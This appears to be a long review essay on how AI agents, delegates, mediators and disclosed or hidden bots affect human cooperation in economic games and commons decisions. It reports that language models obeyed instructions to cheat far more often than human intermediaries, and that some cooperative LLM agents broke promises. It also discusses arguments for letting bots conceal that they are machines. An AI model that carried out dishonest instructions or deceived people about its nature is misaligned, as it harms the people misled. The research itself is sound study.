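Experiments with simulated self-driving cars cast doubt on the commitment explanation, which assumes that delegation helps because people cannot change their minds. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) found in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* that people programmed their cars to cooperate more than they did when driving themselves. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans played in groups of four. Each time their car stopped, they could turn on the air conditioning for their own comfort or leave it off to help the environment. Half decided at each stop, and the other half programmed the choice in advance. Those who programmed it left the air conditioning off significantly more often, whatever their social value orientation.

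Carne, in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, summarises the study's five experiments, which had 1,225 participants in total. In the third, participants could reprogram their cars during the game, and they still cooperated more than people who drove themselves. Because they could revise their programs when disappointed, a binding commitment cannot be the whole explanation. De Melo and colleagues argue instead that programming makes the immediate selfish reward less prominent. The machine itself may not matter much. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite related work by de Melo's team in which people who stated in advance what they would do in each situation, with no mention of programming an agent, behaved just as fairly as people who programmed one.

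These results surprised the researchers. Gratch said in a USC Institute for Creative Technologies press release, *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), that the team had expected artificial representatives to make people more selfish, because human ones sometimes do. In one experiment that Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite, people who had to share money through a human intermediary tended to choose the ones who gave away the least.

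### When delegation makes people less honest

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found the effect Gratch had expected. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned 1 cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others delegated the reports to a program through one of three interfaces.

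| How participants reported the rolls | Participants who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

People cheated more when they could be less precise about what the program should do. Köbis and colleagues explain that someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to tell the machine to lie. The 15% honesty figure for the dial exaggerates the contrast, because only one of its seven settings counted as fully honest, and a person choosing at random would have picked it 14% of the time. However, the main results also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of classifying people.

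The interface explains some of the difference from the cooperation experiments. In the collective-risk games, people entered or chose explicit contributions, much like writing a rule for each roll. With a dial between "help the group" and "maximise my earnings", they might have chosen more selfish agents without having to think about who would pay. But the interface cannot explain all of the difference, because even people who wrote explicit rules were less honest than people who reported the rolls themselves.

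The tasks also gave people different reasons to behave well. A false die report brings a certain gain at the researchers' expense, and nobody can respond to it. In a threshold game at 90% risk, an agent that gives nothing may cause its owner to lose everything. This difference does not explain the results for the cars, where the selfish choice always paid more. There, how people behave without an agent may matter more. Almost everyone who reported their own die rolls was honest, so delegation could hardly improve on that. In social dilemmas, many people who play directly act selfishly, which leaves room for forethought to help.

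In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. Human intermediaries obeyed only about 25 to 40 percent of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The models obeyed about 95 percent in the die task and 60 percent in a task where participants could underreport income to avoid a tax that went to the Red Cross. Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current models may refuse more often. In a group that depends on contributions, an obedient delegate will carry out a plan to free-ride as reliably as a promise to pay.

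### A mediator that plays for those who opt in

An ordinary delegate commits one person without committing anyone else, so free-riders can exploit its owner. Game theorists have proposed solving this with a mediator, a third party that plays for everyone who opts in and chooses their moves according to who else has opted in. The mediator publishes its full plan in advance, and anyone may stay out and play directly.

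Suppose two players each earn 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player earns 0 and the defector earns 3. The mediator cooperates for both players if both opt in, and defects for a player who opts in alone. The first player's earnings are as follows:

| First player's choice | Second player opts in | Second player cooperates directly | Second player defects directly |
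|---|---|---|---|
| Opt in | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate directly | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect directly | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Opting in is never worse than either alternative, and it is better than both if the other player also opts in. A selfish player therefore has a reason to use the mediator and no reason to fear exploitation. But if each player expects the other to defect directly, neither gains by opting in alone, so the mediator makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.

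Choosing the mediator's rule is harder in larger groups. In the four-player public goods game, a mediator could contribute everyone's 100 tokens only if all four opt in. Each player then earns 150, but if anyone stays out, everyone ends with 100. This removes the gain from free-riding but lets one absent or stubborn player block the group. If the mediator also contributes when only three opt in, those three earn 112.5 each, but the fourth can earn 212.5 by staying out and keeping their tokens.

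A contract instead moves money between players according to what they do. In the two-player game, both could agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2. The defector then ends with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Unlike a mediator, a contract needs someone who can enforce payments.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both arrangements with six language models in four games, including the two-player game above and a three-player public goods game. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. The models proposed mediators or contracts, voted on them, and then decided whether to use the winning proposal. The table shows earnings on a scale where 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate.

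| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Playing repeatedly with the same partners | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.80 |

Reputation systems, in which the models changed partners and saw each partner's record, scored 0.32 and 0.23 in two versions, lower than repeated play. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most, mediators, contracts and repeated play all scored about 1. Two of the weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to opt in to the winning mediator, which explains much of the lower average for mediators before the simulated switching.

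Designing a good mediator was also harder in the public goods game. In the two-player game above and a game about trust, 80 to 89 percent of the proposed mediators gave each model a reason to opt in if the others did. That rate was about 22 percent lower in the public goods game. By contrast, 94 percent of the contracts in the public goods game made cooperating at least as profitable as defecting, whatever the others did. All the players were programs that could calculate payoffs and had no feelings about losing control, so people may use mediators much less readily.

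### Control over a delegate

Of the four autonomy criteria, delegation does best on authorisation, because the person affected chooses the agent and it spends only that person's money. But in both collective-risk experiments, participants assigned to the delegation condition had to delegate. When Köbis and colleagues made delegation optional, about half of participants used it. In the bargaining experiment by Zhu and colleagues, only 19 percent of people preferred a delegate, while 44 percent preferred an adviser they could overrule. The delegate's benefit to groups in that experiment was also no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing several kinds of assistance. Making delegation compulsory would therefore override a clear preference in return for an uncertain benefit.

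People can authorise an agent without understanding what it will do. Participants in the 2025 experiment passed a test on the instructions, yet their agents often missed the target, because the result depended on how four programs interacted. A preview would help by showing people, before they commit, what their agent would contribute in a generous group, in a group with one free-rider, and in a group of copies of itself. The owner of a reciprocal agent would see how easily cooperation collapses in a group of such agents. If the agent were a language model, a preview would be more necessary but less reliable, because a language model's contributions are harder to predict than those of a fixed rule.

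The criterion of refusal conflicts with commitment, because people who can withdraw at any moment are hardly committed. But if they cannot withdraw, they may have to watch an agent spend their savings on a group that has no chance of success. The experiments with cars suggest that people can keep the right to reprogram the agent without losing all the benefit. A group could also allow changes at fixed intervals, as between the two games in 2025, or have the agent stop automatically once the target is out of reach. Zhu and colleagues propose giving users a short period to veto each action, although their delegate may have helped partly because users could not interfere.

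An agent that contributes for someone generally acts on that person's own reasons rather than trying to change them, but its settings can influence those reasons. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation*, a study of Chinese participants and self-driving cars, found that people who could modify the system's decisions cooperated more when its initial settings were more cooperative. A water authority could raise contributions by giving farmers agents set to contribute generously. Requiring each farmer to enter an amount would show more clearly whether they agreed to it.

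Other group members also have reason to want to know who has delegated. Zhu and colleagues hid this from players so that they would judge offers on their merits, but someone deciding whether to trust a promise would want to know whether a program will carry it out. A mediator avoids this problem by publishing its plan. But if a mediator requires everyone to join, people may not be free to refuse in practice. In the four-player game, one refusal costs each of the others 50 tokens, so they would have good reason to pressure whoever refused.

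## Do the effects survive when people know about the agent?

Several of the agents that raised cooperation were hidden from the people they influenced. Under the hidden-influence account of manipulation, the decisive test is whether such an agent still raises cooperation once people know about it. If it doesn't, anyone who tells people about it loses the added cooperation.

A full test of whether an agent's effect survives disclosure needs three conditions: no agent, a hidden agent and the same agent disclosed. Most experiments have had only two of them. Suppose people cooperate 50 percent of the time without an agent, 65 percent with a hidden one and 60 percent with a disclosed one. Disclosure then lowers cooperation by 5 percentage points, but the disclosed agent still raises it by 10 compared with no agent. If people cooperated only 50 percent of the time with the disclosed agent, the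 whole effect would have depended on concealment.

### Labelling a partner as a machine

Much of the evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people in the United States and Canada play at least 50 rounds with one partner. About half played another person and half played a bot. Within each half, the researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and told the rest the opposite. This separates the effect of how a partner plays from the effect of what people believe the partner is.

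The bot used an algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) had compared S++ with 24 other algorithms, and only S++ performed near the top on every measure.

Averaged over both labels, people cooperated in 46 percent of rounds with bots and 41 percent with humans. Believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about 10 points. If that cost was the same for both kinds of partner, the four conditions come out roughly as follows:

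| Actual partner | Participants told "human" | Participants told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Bot | 51% | 41% |
| Human | 46% | 36% |

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues concluded that disclosure cancels the bot's advantage, which is true when the bot is compared with a partner whom people know to be human. But the bot's way of playing still added about 5 points whether people were told they were playing with a bot or a human, so that part of its effect doesn't depend on concealment. The bot also kept cooperation steady while cooperation between humans declined, so by the end the disclosed bot did about as well as a known human.

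The label made no significant difference in the first round. From the second round on, people cooperated less with partners labeled as bots, whatever those partners had done, and the gap remained after 50 rounds. The algorithm, S++, may have contributed. It lowers its target payoff when its partner defects, which makes it less likely to seek mutual cooperation, and its target fell further when people knew it was a bot. A bot with a fixed rule would not have worsened people's initial reluctance in this way.

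The researchers also told 190 people that they were playing a bot and that people do better if they treat it like a human. These participants behaved almost exactly like those who had learned only that it was a bot. The advice gave them little reason to change, since the researchers did not explain how the bot would respond to cooperation or defection.

### Exploiting a machine without guilt

People might cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to be selfish, or because they feel free to take advantage of them. In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues compared these explanations in single-round games. In the prisoner's dilemma, 49 percent of people cooperated with a human and 36 percent with an AI. The margin of error on that gap is about 14 points, so this game alone is weak evidence of a difference.

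A trust game gave a much clearer result. The first player could end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player, who then chose between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player got nothing. First players trusted an AI about as often as a human (78 and 74 percent). But 75 percent of second players chose the fair split when a human had trusted them, compared with 34 percent when an AI had. Second players had expected both kinds of partner to be about equally cooperative. People reported feeling guilty about exploiting humans but not about exploiting AI.

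In another of the games, defecting against a cooperative partner would have cost participants money, and they cooperated about as often with an AI as with a human. The gap therefore appears mainly when people can make money by exploiting their partner. This is a problem for designers who disclose that a generous player is a bot, since people would probably believe that it will give and still feel free to keep their own money.

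*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled two-party studies published from 2003 to 2024 in which human and artificial partners performed equally well. People were 0.65 standard deviations less willing to help or share with an artificial partner than with a human one. In strategic economic games, the average gap was 0.09, with a confidence interval from 0.18 lower to 0.01 higher. People seem to be reluctant to help or share with machines, but to treat them much more like people when the outcome depends on both players.

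An AI can also play for a person who keeps the winnings, so exploiting the AI hurts that person. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, tested this situation with ChatGPT in five two-player games. In the prisoner's dilemma, 56 percent of participants cooperated when the other person decided and 49 percent when ChatGPT decided for that person. Letting people adjust ChatGPT to their preferences did not restore the payoffs lost when it played for them. Participants answered for both cases side by side, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently.

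### When people can talk to the agent

Players in these experiments could not talk, and talking changes the results. Without messages, Crandall and colleagues found that S++ and a human partner both cooperated in fewer than 30 percent of rounds. The researchers then let the program send messages from a fixed list, describing its strategy, and take its partner's proposals into account. In their final study, with 66 participants and three different games, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, between two people and between a person and the program. However, the interface hid the partner's identity, and many participants could not tell the program from a person.

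Anwar and Georgalos tested conversation with a partner that the instructions identified as a chatbot powered by a large language model. One free-form chat before play raised participants' cooperation from 49 to 84 percent, and chatting before every round raised it to 85 percent. When participants chatted before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, so no machine penalty remained.

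The payoffs help to explain why. Two cooperators earned 30 points each, two defectors earned 17 each, and someone who defected against a cooperator earned 37. After each round there was an 80 percent chance of another. Defecting once against GPT-5.2 therefore gained 7 points, but if the model then stopped cooperating, the defector would lose 13 points in each later round, for an average total of 52. The model almost always cooperated at the start and did retaliate. A player who expected this had a selfish reason to cooperate, and a short conversation was enough to create that expectation. In the one-round games run by Karpus and colleagues, the machine had no chance to retaliate.

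This experiment shows how well a disclosed agent can do, but not how much disclosure reduces cooperation, if at all, because everyone who played GPT-5.2 knew it was an AI. It also had no human pairs without chat, so there may have been no machine penalty for chat to remove. The researchers ran the GPT-5.2 chats in Lancaster, but the human pairs and the games without chat in Birmingham. A difference between the student populations could hardly explain a 35-point gap, but it might explain an 8-point one. Human pairs also had only 40 seconds for each chat, while people had 120 seconds with the model. The 8-point advantage is therefore doubtful, although the disclosed AI did at least about as well as a human.

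Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, came closer to measuring the effect of disclosure. Their 1,152 participants played ten prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages before each one. In one version, participants knew whether their partners were people or machines. In another, the researchers withheld this without stating anything false. They instructed the language model to be selfish, always helpful, or fair, which meant balancing its own interest against the common one with slightly more weight on its own. When participants knew what their partners were, they cooperated with fair agents about as much as with humans, but significantly less with selfish and always-helpful agents. The main results were the same when this information was withheld.

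The always-helpful agents failed even though participants rated them as more trustworthy than humans. Participants were divided over whether other people would return these agents' kindness or exploit it. GPT-5.2 was also very cooperative, but it met the same person repeatedly and could stop cooperating, while the always-helpful agents met each person once and never defected.

Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most with the fair agents, which broke a few of their promises. This result is awkward for anyone who wants an honest agent, but it does not show that breaking promises helped, because the three kinds of agent also differed in other ways.

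### Labels in groups

Mutzner and colleagues found no detectable effect of labelling one member of a four-player public goods game as an AI. This may be because a player who gives less on account of the bot also reduces the earnings of the two other humans. Makovi and colleagues did find that players cooperated less with partners they believed were machines, but this difference disappeared when players could both reward and punish. Offers to cut links to defectors also still worked when players could see that bots had made them.

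Other group experiments are less encouraging. In one described by Tsvetkova and colleagues, mixed groups whose members could identify the bots did no better than all-human groups. In another, people knew that some players were artificial but not which ones. The bots' immediate neighbours cooperated slightly more, but cooperation across the whole network did not rise significantly.

Labelling a group member as AI can do more harm when people can treat that member differently from the rest. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to split 12 points. Any two could agree on a split, even one that left the third with nothing. All the players were human, but the researchers labelled some of them as AI. In mixed groups, those players earned about 18 percent less per round (£0.73 compared with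 £0.88). They were left out of the final agreement slightly more often, but most of the gap came from getting fewer points when they were included. The gap did not shrink noticeably over ten rounds.

Describing the AI as acting for a human barely narrowed the gap, which was £0.148 with that description and £0.160 when the AI was supposedly acting for itself. People who send an openly artificial delegate to negotiate their share of a climate target or a water bill might therefore pay more, which gives them a reason to hide that they are using AI. Dvorak and colleagues found that participants delegated 41 percent of decisions when nobody would know and 38 percent when their partner would.

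Bargaining over a fixed sum isn't a social dilemma, and the label mainly affected who got the money. Players earned £0.81 a round in groups where everyone was labelled human and £0.77 in groups where everyone was labelled AI. The difference within mixed groups was much larger.

AI can also affect a public good without joining the group. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) ran a single-round public goods game at the University of Bonn, with four players and 20 tokens each. Participants who could not use AI gave 9.53 tokens on average when nobody else could use it either, but 7.39 when they knew other members might consult it, a drop of 22 percent. The paper's figure of 29 percent is the difference as a share of the lower average.

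The share of conditional cooperators barely changed, but participants felt more distant from people who might use AI and thought those people would consider a lower contribution appropriate. There was only one round, so they could not find out whether they were wrong. They may also have resented being denied a tool that others had, and the experiment cannot separate this resentment from suspicion of AI.

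### What explains the split?

The prisoner's dilemma experiments differ most clearly in whether people could talk.

| Study | Could players talk? | How often they met the same partner | Cooperation with a partner labelled as AI, compared with a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | No | At least 50 rounds | About 10 points lower |
| Karpus and colleagues | No | Once | 13 points lower |
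| Dvorak and colleagues | No | Once | 7 points lower |
| Wang and colleagues, always-helpful agents | Yes | Once | Significantly lower |
| Wang and colleagues, fair agents | Yes | Once | No significant difference |
| Anwar and Georgalos | Yes | About 5 rounds | About 8 points higher |

Conversation seems to help, but it isn't enough if people can safely exploit the agent, since the always-helpful agents could talk too. The best results came from agents that could explain themselves and did not cooperate unconditionally. None of these experiments varied both the label and the opportunity to talk, which would directly test whether conversation removes the penalty.

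Conversation explains the difference between these studies better than their dates do, although only recent models can hold a free conversation. People may have become used to AI since Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues collected their data in 2017 and 2018, long before most people had talked to a capable chatbot, and both studies with conversation appeared in 2026. But the bargaining and Bonn experiments, in which players could not talk to an AI, also appeared in 2026 and still found large effects.

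How people treat machines also varies by country. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. The participants cooperated equally with humans and AI and felt much the same about exploiting either, so a lack of guilt towards machines is not universal. But country cannot explain why conversation went so well in Britain, because earlier studies in Western countries had generally found that people behave more selfishly towards machines.

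In groups, the penalty seems to depend on whether people can single out the machine. Someone making an offer can give an AI less than a human, but someone contributing to a common pot can't, and can't tell from the pooled total what the AI did. The Bonn result doesn't fit this pattern, because contributions fell even though nobody could be singled out. In that study, though, any of the other three members might have been using AI, and participants never saw what the group gave. The effect might fade if people can see that contributions aren't falling.

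### Knowing what the agent is and what it is for

Nearly all of these experiments dealt only with whether people knew that an agent was artificial. Full disclosure would also cover what the agent does and why. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues recognised this limit and suggested telling participants in future experiments about a bot's ability to learn and its tendency to cooperate.

The results so far suggest that learning an agent's identity and learning its method can have opposite effects on cooperation. People cooperated less when Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues disclosed the identity of S++ without its method, but more when Crandall and colleagues let a version of the same algorithm describe its plans without disclosing its identity. GPT-5.2's partners knew what it was and could ask what it intended to do, and their cooperation rose sharply. Participants may mistrust an agent identified as a machine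 mainly because they don't know how it will behave.

Full disclosure is likely to weaken the effect of unconditional generosity and strengthen the effects of matching, reciprocity and published sanctions. A free-rider who learns that a bot gives 100 tokens whatever players do knows that holding back carries no risk. Players who learn that a bot will match what each of them gives, however, have a new reason to contribute.

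None of the experiments tested the effect of disclosing the agent's goal. Players who read that a bot is there to make them give more might resist it, or might welcome it if they want the group to succeed. An experiment could compare groups with no agent, an unlabelled agent, a labelled agent, and a labelled agent whose goal and method the instructions explain. It should also check that players understood the explanation, because if nobody read it, full disclosure would seem not to reduce cooperation.

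### Is concealment justified if people benefit?

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues made a case for letting some machines hide that they are machines. In their experiment, people who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more. If prejudice against machines lowers people's earnings, hiding the machine might serve their interests. The researchers compared this to orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen so that a musician's gender cannot influence the jury. They argued only that people might choose not to know whether a partner is human for the sake of better results, not that machines deserve fair treatment.

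Two differences weaken the comparison with blind auditions. The jury knows that the screen is there and what it hides. A musician's gender also has no bearing on how well they play, whereas whether a partner can be hurt matters to someone who cooperates partly out of concern for that partner. For such a person, labeling the agent corrects a false belief and doesn't just trigger a prejudice.

The deception may also benefit people other than those deceived. Conditional cooperators who give more in response to a generous bot they don't know about can lose money, while free-riders share in what the cooperators give.

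Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues accepted that the people who interact with machines should decide whether the machines may hide what they are, because concealment without their consent would violate their autonomy and dignity. But a machine cannot ask for permission to pass as human without revealing itself. People would have to agree beforehand on a policy that allows deception in certain situations, and the researchers left open whether such a policy could be ethical. A vote would not fully solve the problem, since in Sunstein's view a majority cannot consent to manipulation on behalf of the minority. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, commenting on the study in Nature Middle East (2019), hoped people would have a right to know they are dealing with a machine in most situations, and at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

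A compromise might be to have the group agree that some members may be artificial, without learning which ones. Dvorak and colleagues found that people who did not know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding were as cooperative as people who knew they faced a person, even though they expected others to delegate. In Bonn, however, knowing that others might use AI lowered contributions. A general notice may also not satisfy the European duty to tell people when they are interacting directly with an AI system.

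Concealment can also damage trust in groups that contain no hidden agent. The drop in Bonn was about 11 percent of the endowment, similar to the 10 points that Ishowo-Oloko's bots gained by passing as human. If people widely knew that groups might contain hidden agents, suspicion could cause a drop of that size in every group. Promises that a group contains only people might not help much. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), people paid to punish others for using language models, and punished those who reported low use more harshly than those whose low use they could observe.

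People are also more likely to discover some agents than others. In a study by Dvorak and colleagues, 647 people could tell AI decisions from human ones only when they also saw written justifications. A silent bot might therefore stay hidden for a long time. An agent that talks would be easier to detect, but it also has the least need to hide. None of these experiments revealed a hidden agent and then let the same people keep playing, so they cannot show how much cooperation a group would lose after finding out.

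## Would any of this work in real commons and climate decisions?

An agent that raises cooperation when players know about it could still fail in a fishery, an irrigation scheme or a climate treaty. The agents in experiments so far acted on recruited participants or simulated players, and none managed a resource that people depended on for their livelihood. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews the use of machine learning to design rules for auctions, taxes and public goods, and describes this research as largely at a proof-of-concept stage. In *Using Bots to Enhance Human Cooperation*, an undated funding appeal, Christakis's Human Nature Lab sought $1.6 million, partly to test its bots in real settings in the United States and Honduras.

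Some online commons already use bots. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite Wikipedia editing and Reddit moderation, where bots can handle many tasks but also create new kinds of work. These bots mostly maintain the shared resource themselves, so their success is weak evidence that agents could change how much people contribute.

### What the games leave out

Most of the experiments put between two and 24 people in a group. Suppose a bot gives 100 tokens instead of nothing in a group of 1,000. The average contribution each person sees from the others rises by 0.1 tokens, compared with 33 in a group of four. If everyone matched half of that change, the other 999 people would together give 50 tokens more, the same as the three people in the small group. But hardly anyone would notice a change of 0.1 tokens, so a bot's good example probably works only in small groups.

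An honest adviser is also less effective in larger groups. In the flood game, the adviser could point out that one more token might save a player's money. In a large population, one person's payment almost never decides whether the group reaches the target, so an honest adviser can rarely use that argument. Matching grants and published penalties should lose less of their effect, because they change what each person gains regardless of what others do.

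Larger stakes could push the results either way. People who might lose a month's income have more reason to check an agent's figures, which would help an honest adviser and hurt one that relied on inattention. They also have more to gain by free-riding. At Mutzner and colleagues' exchange rate, a fine of 70 tokens would make free-riding unprofitable but cost a player less than 5 pence. Farmers facing a substantial fine might hide what they took or challenge the fine in court.

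Most of the games also gave everyone the same amount to start with, which made an equal split the obvious fair choice. Suppose five households need 30 tokens for flood defences, and one has 30 tokens while the other four have 5 each. They cannot split the cost equally, because each would owe 6 tokens and four of them have only 5. If all five pay the same fraction of their wealth, the richer household pays 18 tokens and the others pay 3 each. If the richer household's building work caused the flooding, the others may think it should pay for everything. An adviser that recommends any of these splits favours one idea of fairness, and people who reject that idea may ignore the advice.

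Real groups argue about the facts too. Cooperation collapsed in Barrett and Dannenberg's games when players did not know where the threshold was, and an agent cannot remove uncertainty that scientists share. Some rules are also very sensitive to measurement errors. The simple rule that Koster and colleagues wrote for their shared pool sharply cuts a free-rider's allocation once the pool is slightly below full. If a fishery used this rule and underestimated a nearly full stock by 5 percent, a boat owner who had returned nothing could lose more than two-thirds of the next allocation.

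Laboratory players spend their own money and answer to nobody, but a negotiator for a village or a country needs an agreement that other people will accept. Even if an agent persuaded every negotiator, a parliament could still reject the agreement. Negotiators may also start from a tougher position, since people sometimes prefer human representatives who concede little.

### People who learn to game the agent

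Few of the experiments gave players enough time, or enough money at stake, to look for loopholes. For example, a rule that divides a common fund according to the fraction of their coins that people invest can reward them for hiding coins. In the earlier example, the richer player invested 5 of 10 coins and received 3.9 back. If that player could hide the other 5, they would appear to have invested 100 percent, and their payout would rise to 6.8 at the poorer players' expense. The laboratory software had a record of everyone's coins, but a village or a tax office often doesn't know how much people have.

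Simulated agents find such loopholes without being told to cheat. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes programs that learned to set taxes for simulated workers. In one, highly skilled workers learned to avoid tax by shifting income between periods. The survey also describes a mathematical model in which a seller announces how prices depend on customers' characteristics, and buyers misreport those characteristics to get a lower price. A seller who believes them keeps losing money at a steady rate, however much data comes in. The seller can fix this by setting some prices at random, so that buyers have no reason to lie, and using those sales to correct the other prices. Random inspections might serve a similar purpose in an irrigation scheme.

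People might also try to influence the training, as Tacchetti and colleagues warn. A large farm that knew an allocator would learn from this year's records could stop contributing whenever its share of the water fell. The allocator might then learn to favour that farm.

### A benchmark from electricity letters

The best field evidence on openly supplied social information involves no AI. *Social norms and energy conservation* (Allcott, 2011) evaluated letters from the company OPOWER that compared American households' electricity use with their neighbours'. Across randomised trials with 600,000 households, the letters cut consumption by 2.0 percent on average, as much as a short-run price rise of 11 to 20 percent would have. *Opower*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, puts the average saving at 0.62 kilowatt-hours a day, about what a 60-watt bulb uses in ten hours. The effect ranged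 from 1.4 to 3.3 percent across twelve utilities. Later trials at many more sites also found savings, mostly between 1 and 2 percent.

The savings partly depended on repeated letters. In Allcott's earlier working paper of the same title, on a pilot in Minnesota, households that received quarterly letters used less electricity just after each one came, then drifted back until the next. But according to J-PAL, households that stopped receiving letters after two years still saved about 0.6 kilowatt-hours a day, while those that kept receiving them saved 50 to 60 percent more. These savings were more durable than the benefit of the cooperative assistants in the flood game, which faded after the opening rounds.

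Saving electricity is an easier request than contributing to a public good, because a household that uses less also pays a smaller bill. The letters contained practical tips as well as comparisons, so the 2 percent saving can't be attributed to social information alone. It is still a sensible benchmark for an AI adviser that openly informs people, and it is far below the gains of 20 or 40 percentage points in some laboratory games. A trial would probably need thousands of households to detect an effect of this size.

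The letters do well on three of the four autonomy criteria. Households could see what the letters were for, throw them away, and judge whether a comparison with real neighbours was relevant. The letters do less well on authorisation, because the programme chose which households received them.

### An AI mediator that drafts common ground

An agent could also help people agree on rules before anyone contributes. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a mediator from two language models and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without talking to one another directly:

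1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One model drafted many possible group statements, and the other predicted how each person would rank them. The program used these predictions to run a simulated election.
3. Participants ranked the leading statements and wrote private criticisms of the winner.
4. The program drafted revised statements, and participants ranked those too. They then chose between the first winner and the revised one.

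Participants knew that an algorithm had produced the statements. In 75 further groups, a sixth person served as a human mediator and also wrote a statement. This person was trained and received a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time, a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still agreed with them more when Tessler and colleagues controlled for length.

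People's own views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, and that difference rose by about 8 points. One person changing sides in a group of five moves it by 40 points, so the average change was equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. Agreement also rose when the human mediator's statement won, but not in groups that only read each other's opinions. This suggests that the method of mediation matters more than whether a machine does it.

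The mediator's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29 percent of the divided groups on average, and their opinions received a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Majorities still gained support more often than minorities did. The team replicated its main results in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the British population, but the participants did not hear the expert testimony that such assemblies normally include.

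None of these participants had to give anything up for what they endorsed. Villagers could all approve a statement that everyone should use less water and then keep using as much as before. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, so villagers who wrongly believed their well was full could agree on a plan that would empty it. Its natural use in a commons would be to draft a rule, such as a fine or a watering schedule, that people could then check, vote on and enforce.

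*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with the free exchange of reasons that Habermas valued. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choice of training data and voting method builds in a view of what deliberation is for. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. This matters in a commons because neighbours who exchange only private messages with a program may agree on a text without coming to trust one another. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives up the chance to build relationships in person.

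In 2026, supporters were still discussing where such a mediator might fit into public decisions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that the mediator could also list a group's disagreements as an agenda for later talks. Another limit is that people must still read, write and return as a discussion develops, so *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. These would save time, but people would again have to foresee what their delegates would do together.

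### Simulated climate treaties

Climate researchers have used artificial agents mainly to stand in for governments. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) presents RICE-N, a simulation of the world's economy and climate. Each region is an agent that learns by trial and error how much to save, trade and cut emissions to maximise the benefit from its own consumption. The regions negotiate every five simulated years, and Zhang and colleagues compared two sets of rules for these negotiations.

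Under bilateral negotiation, each region offers every other region a cut in its own emissions and requests one in return. A region that accepts several proposals commits to the largest cut among them. Under the club rules, regions join by accepting a common minimum cut, and outsiders pay a tariff proportional to how far they fall short of it. Compared with no negotiation, both sets of rules reduced warming, reduced production slightly, and spread the cost of cutting emissions more equally. However, Zhang and colleagues caution that a uniform tariff could work like a carbon tax on developing regions unless richer ones transferred money or technology.

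A promise to cut emissions also needs enforcement. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026) varied the penalty for breaking a promise in a simulation of four identical countries over 70 years.

| Penalty for breaking a promise | Combined reward of the four countries (closer to zero is better) | Peak warming | Largest average cut that a country promised, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
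|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.5 to −88.2 | 1.54 to 1.56 °C | Not reported |
| Low | −85.9 to −85.1 | 1.47 to 1.48 °C | 0.68 |
| Medium | −85.6 to −85.3 | 1.47 °C | 0.83 |
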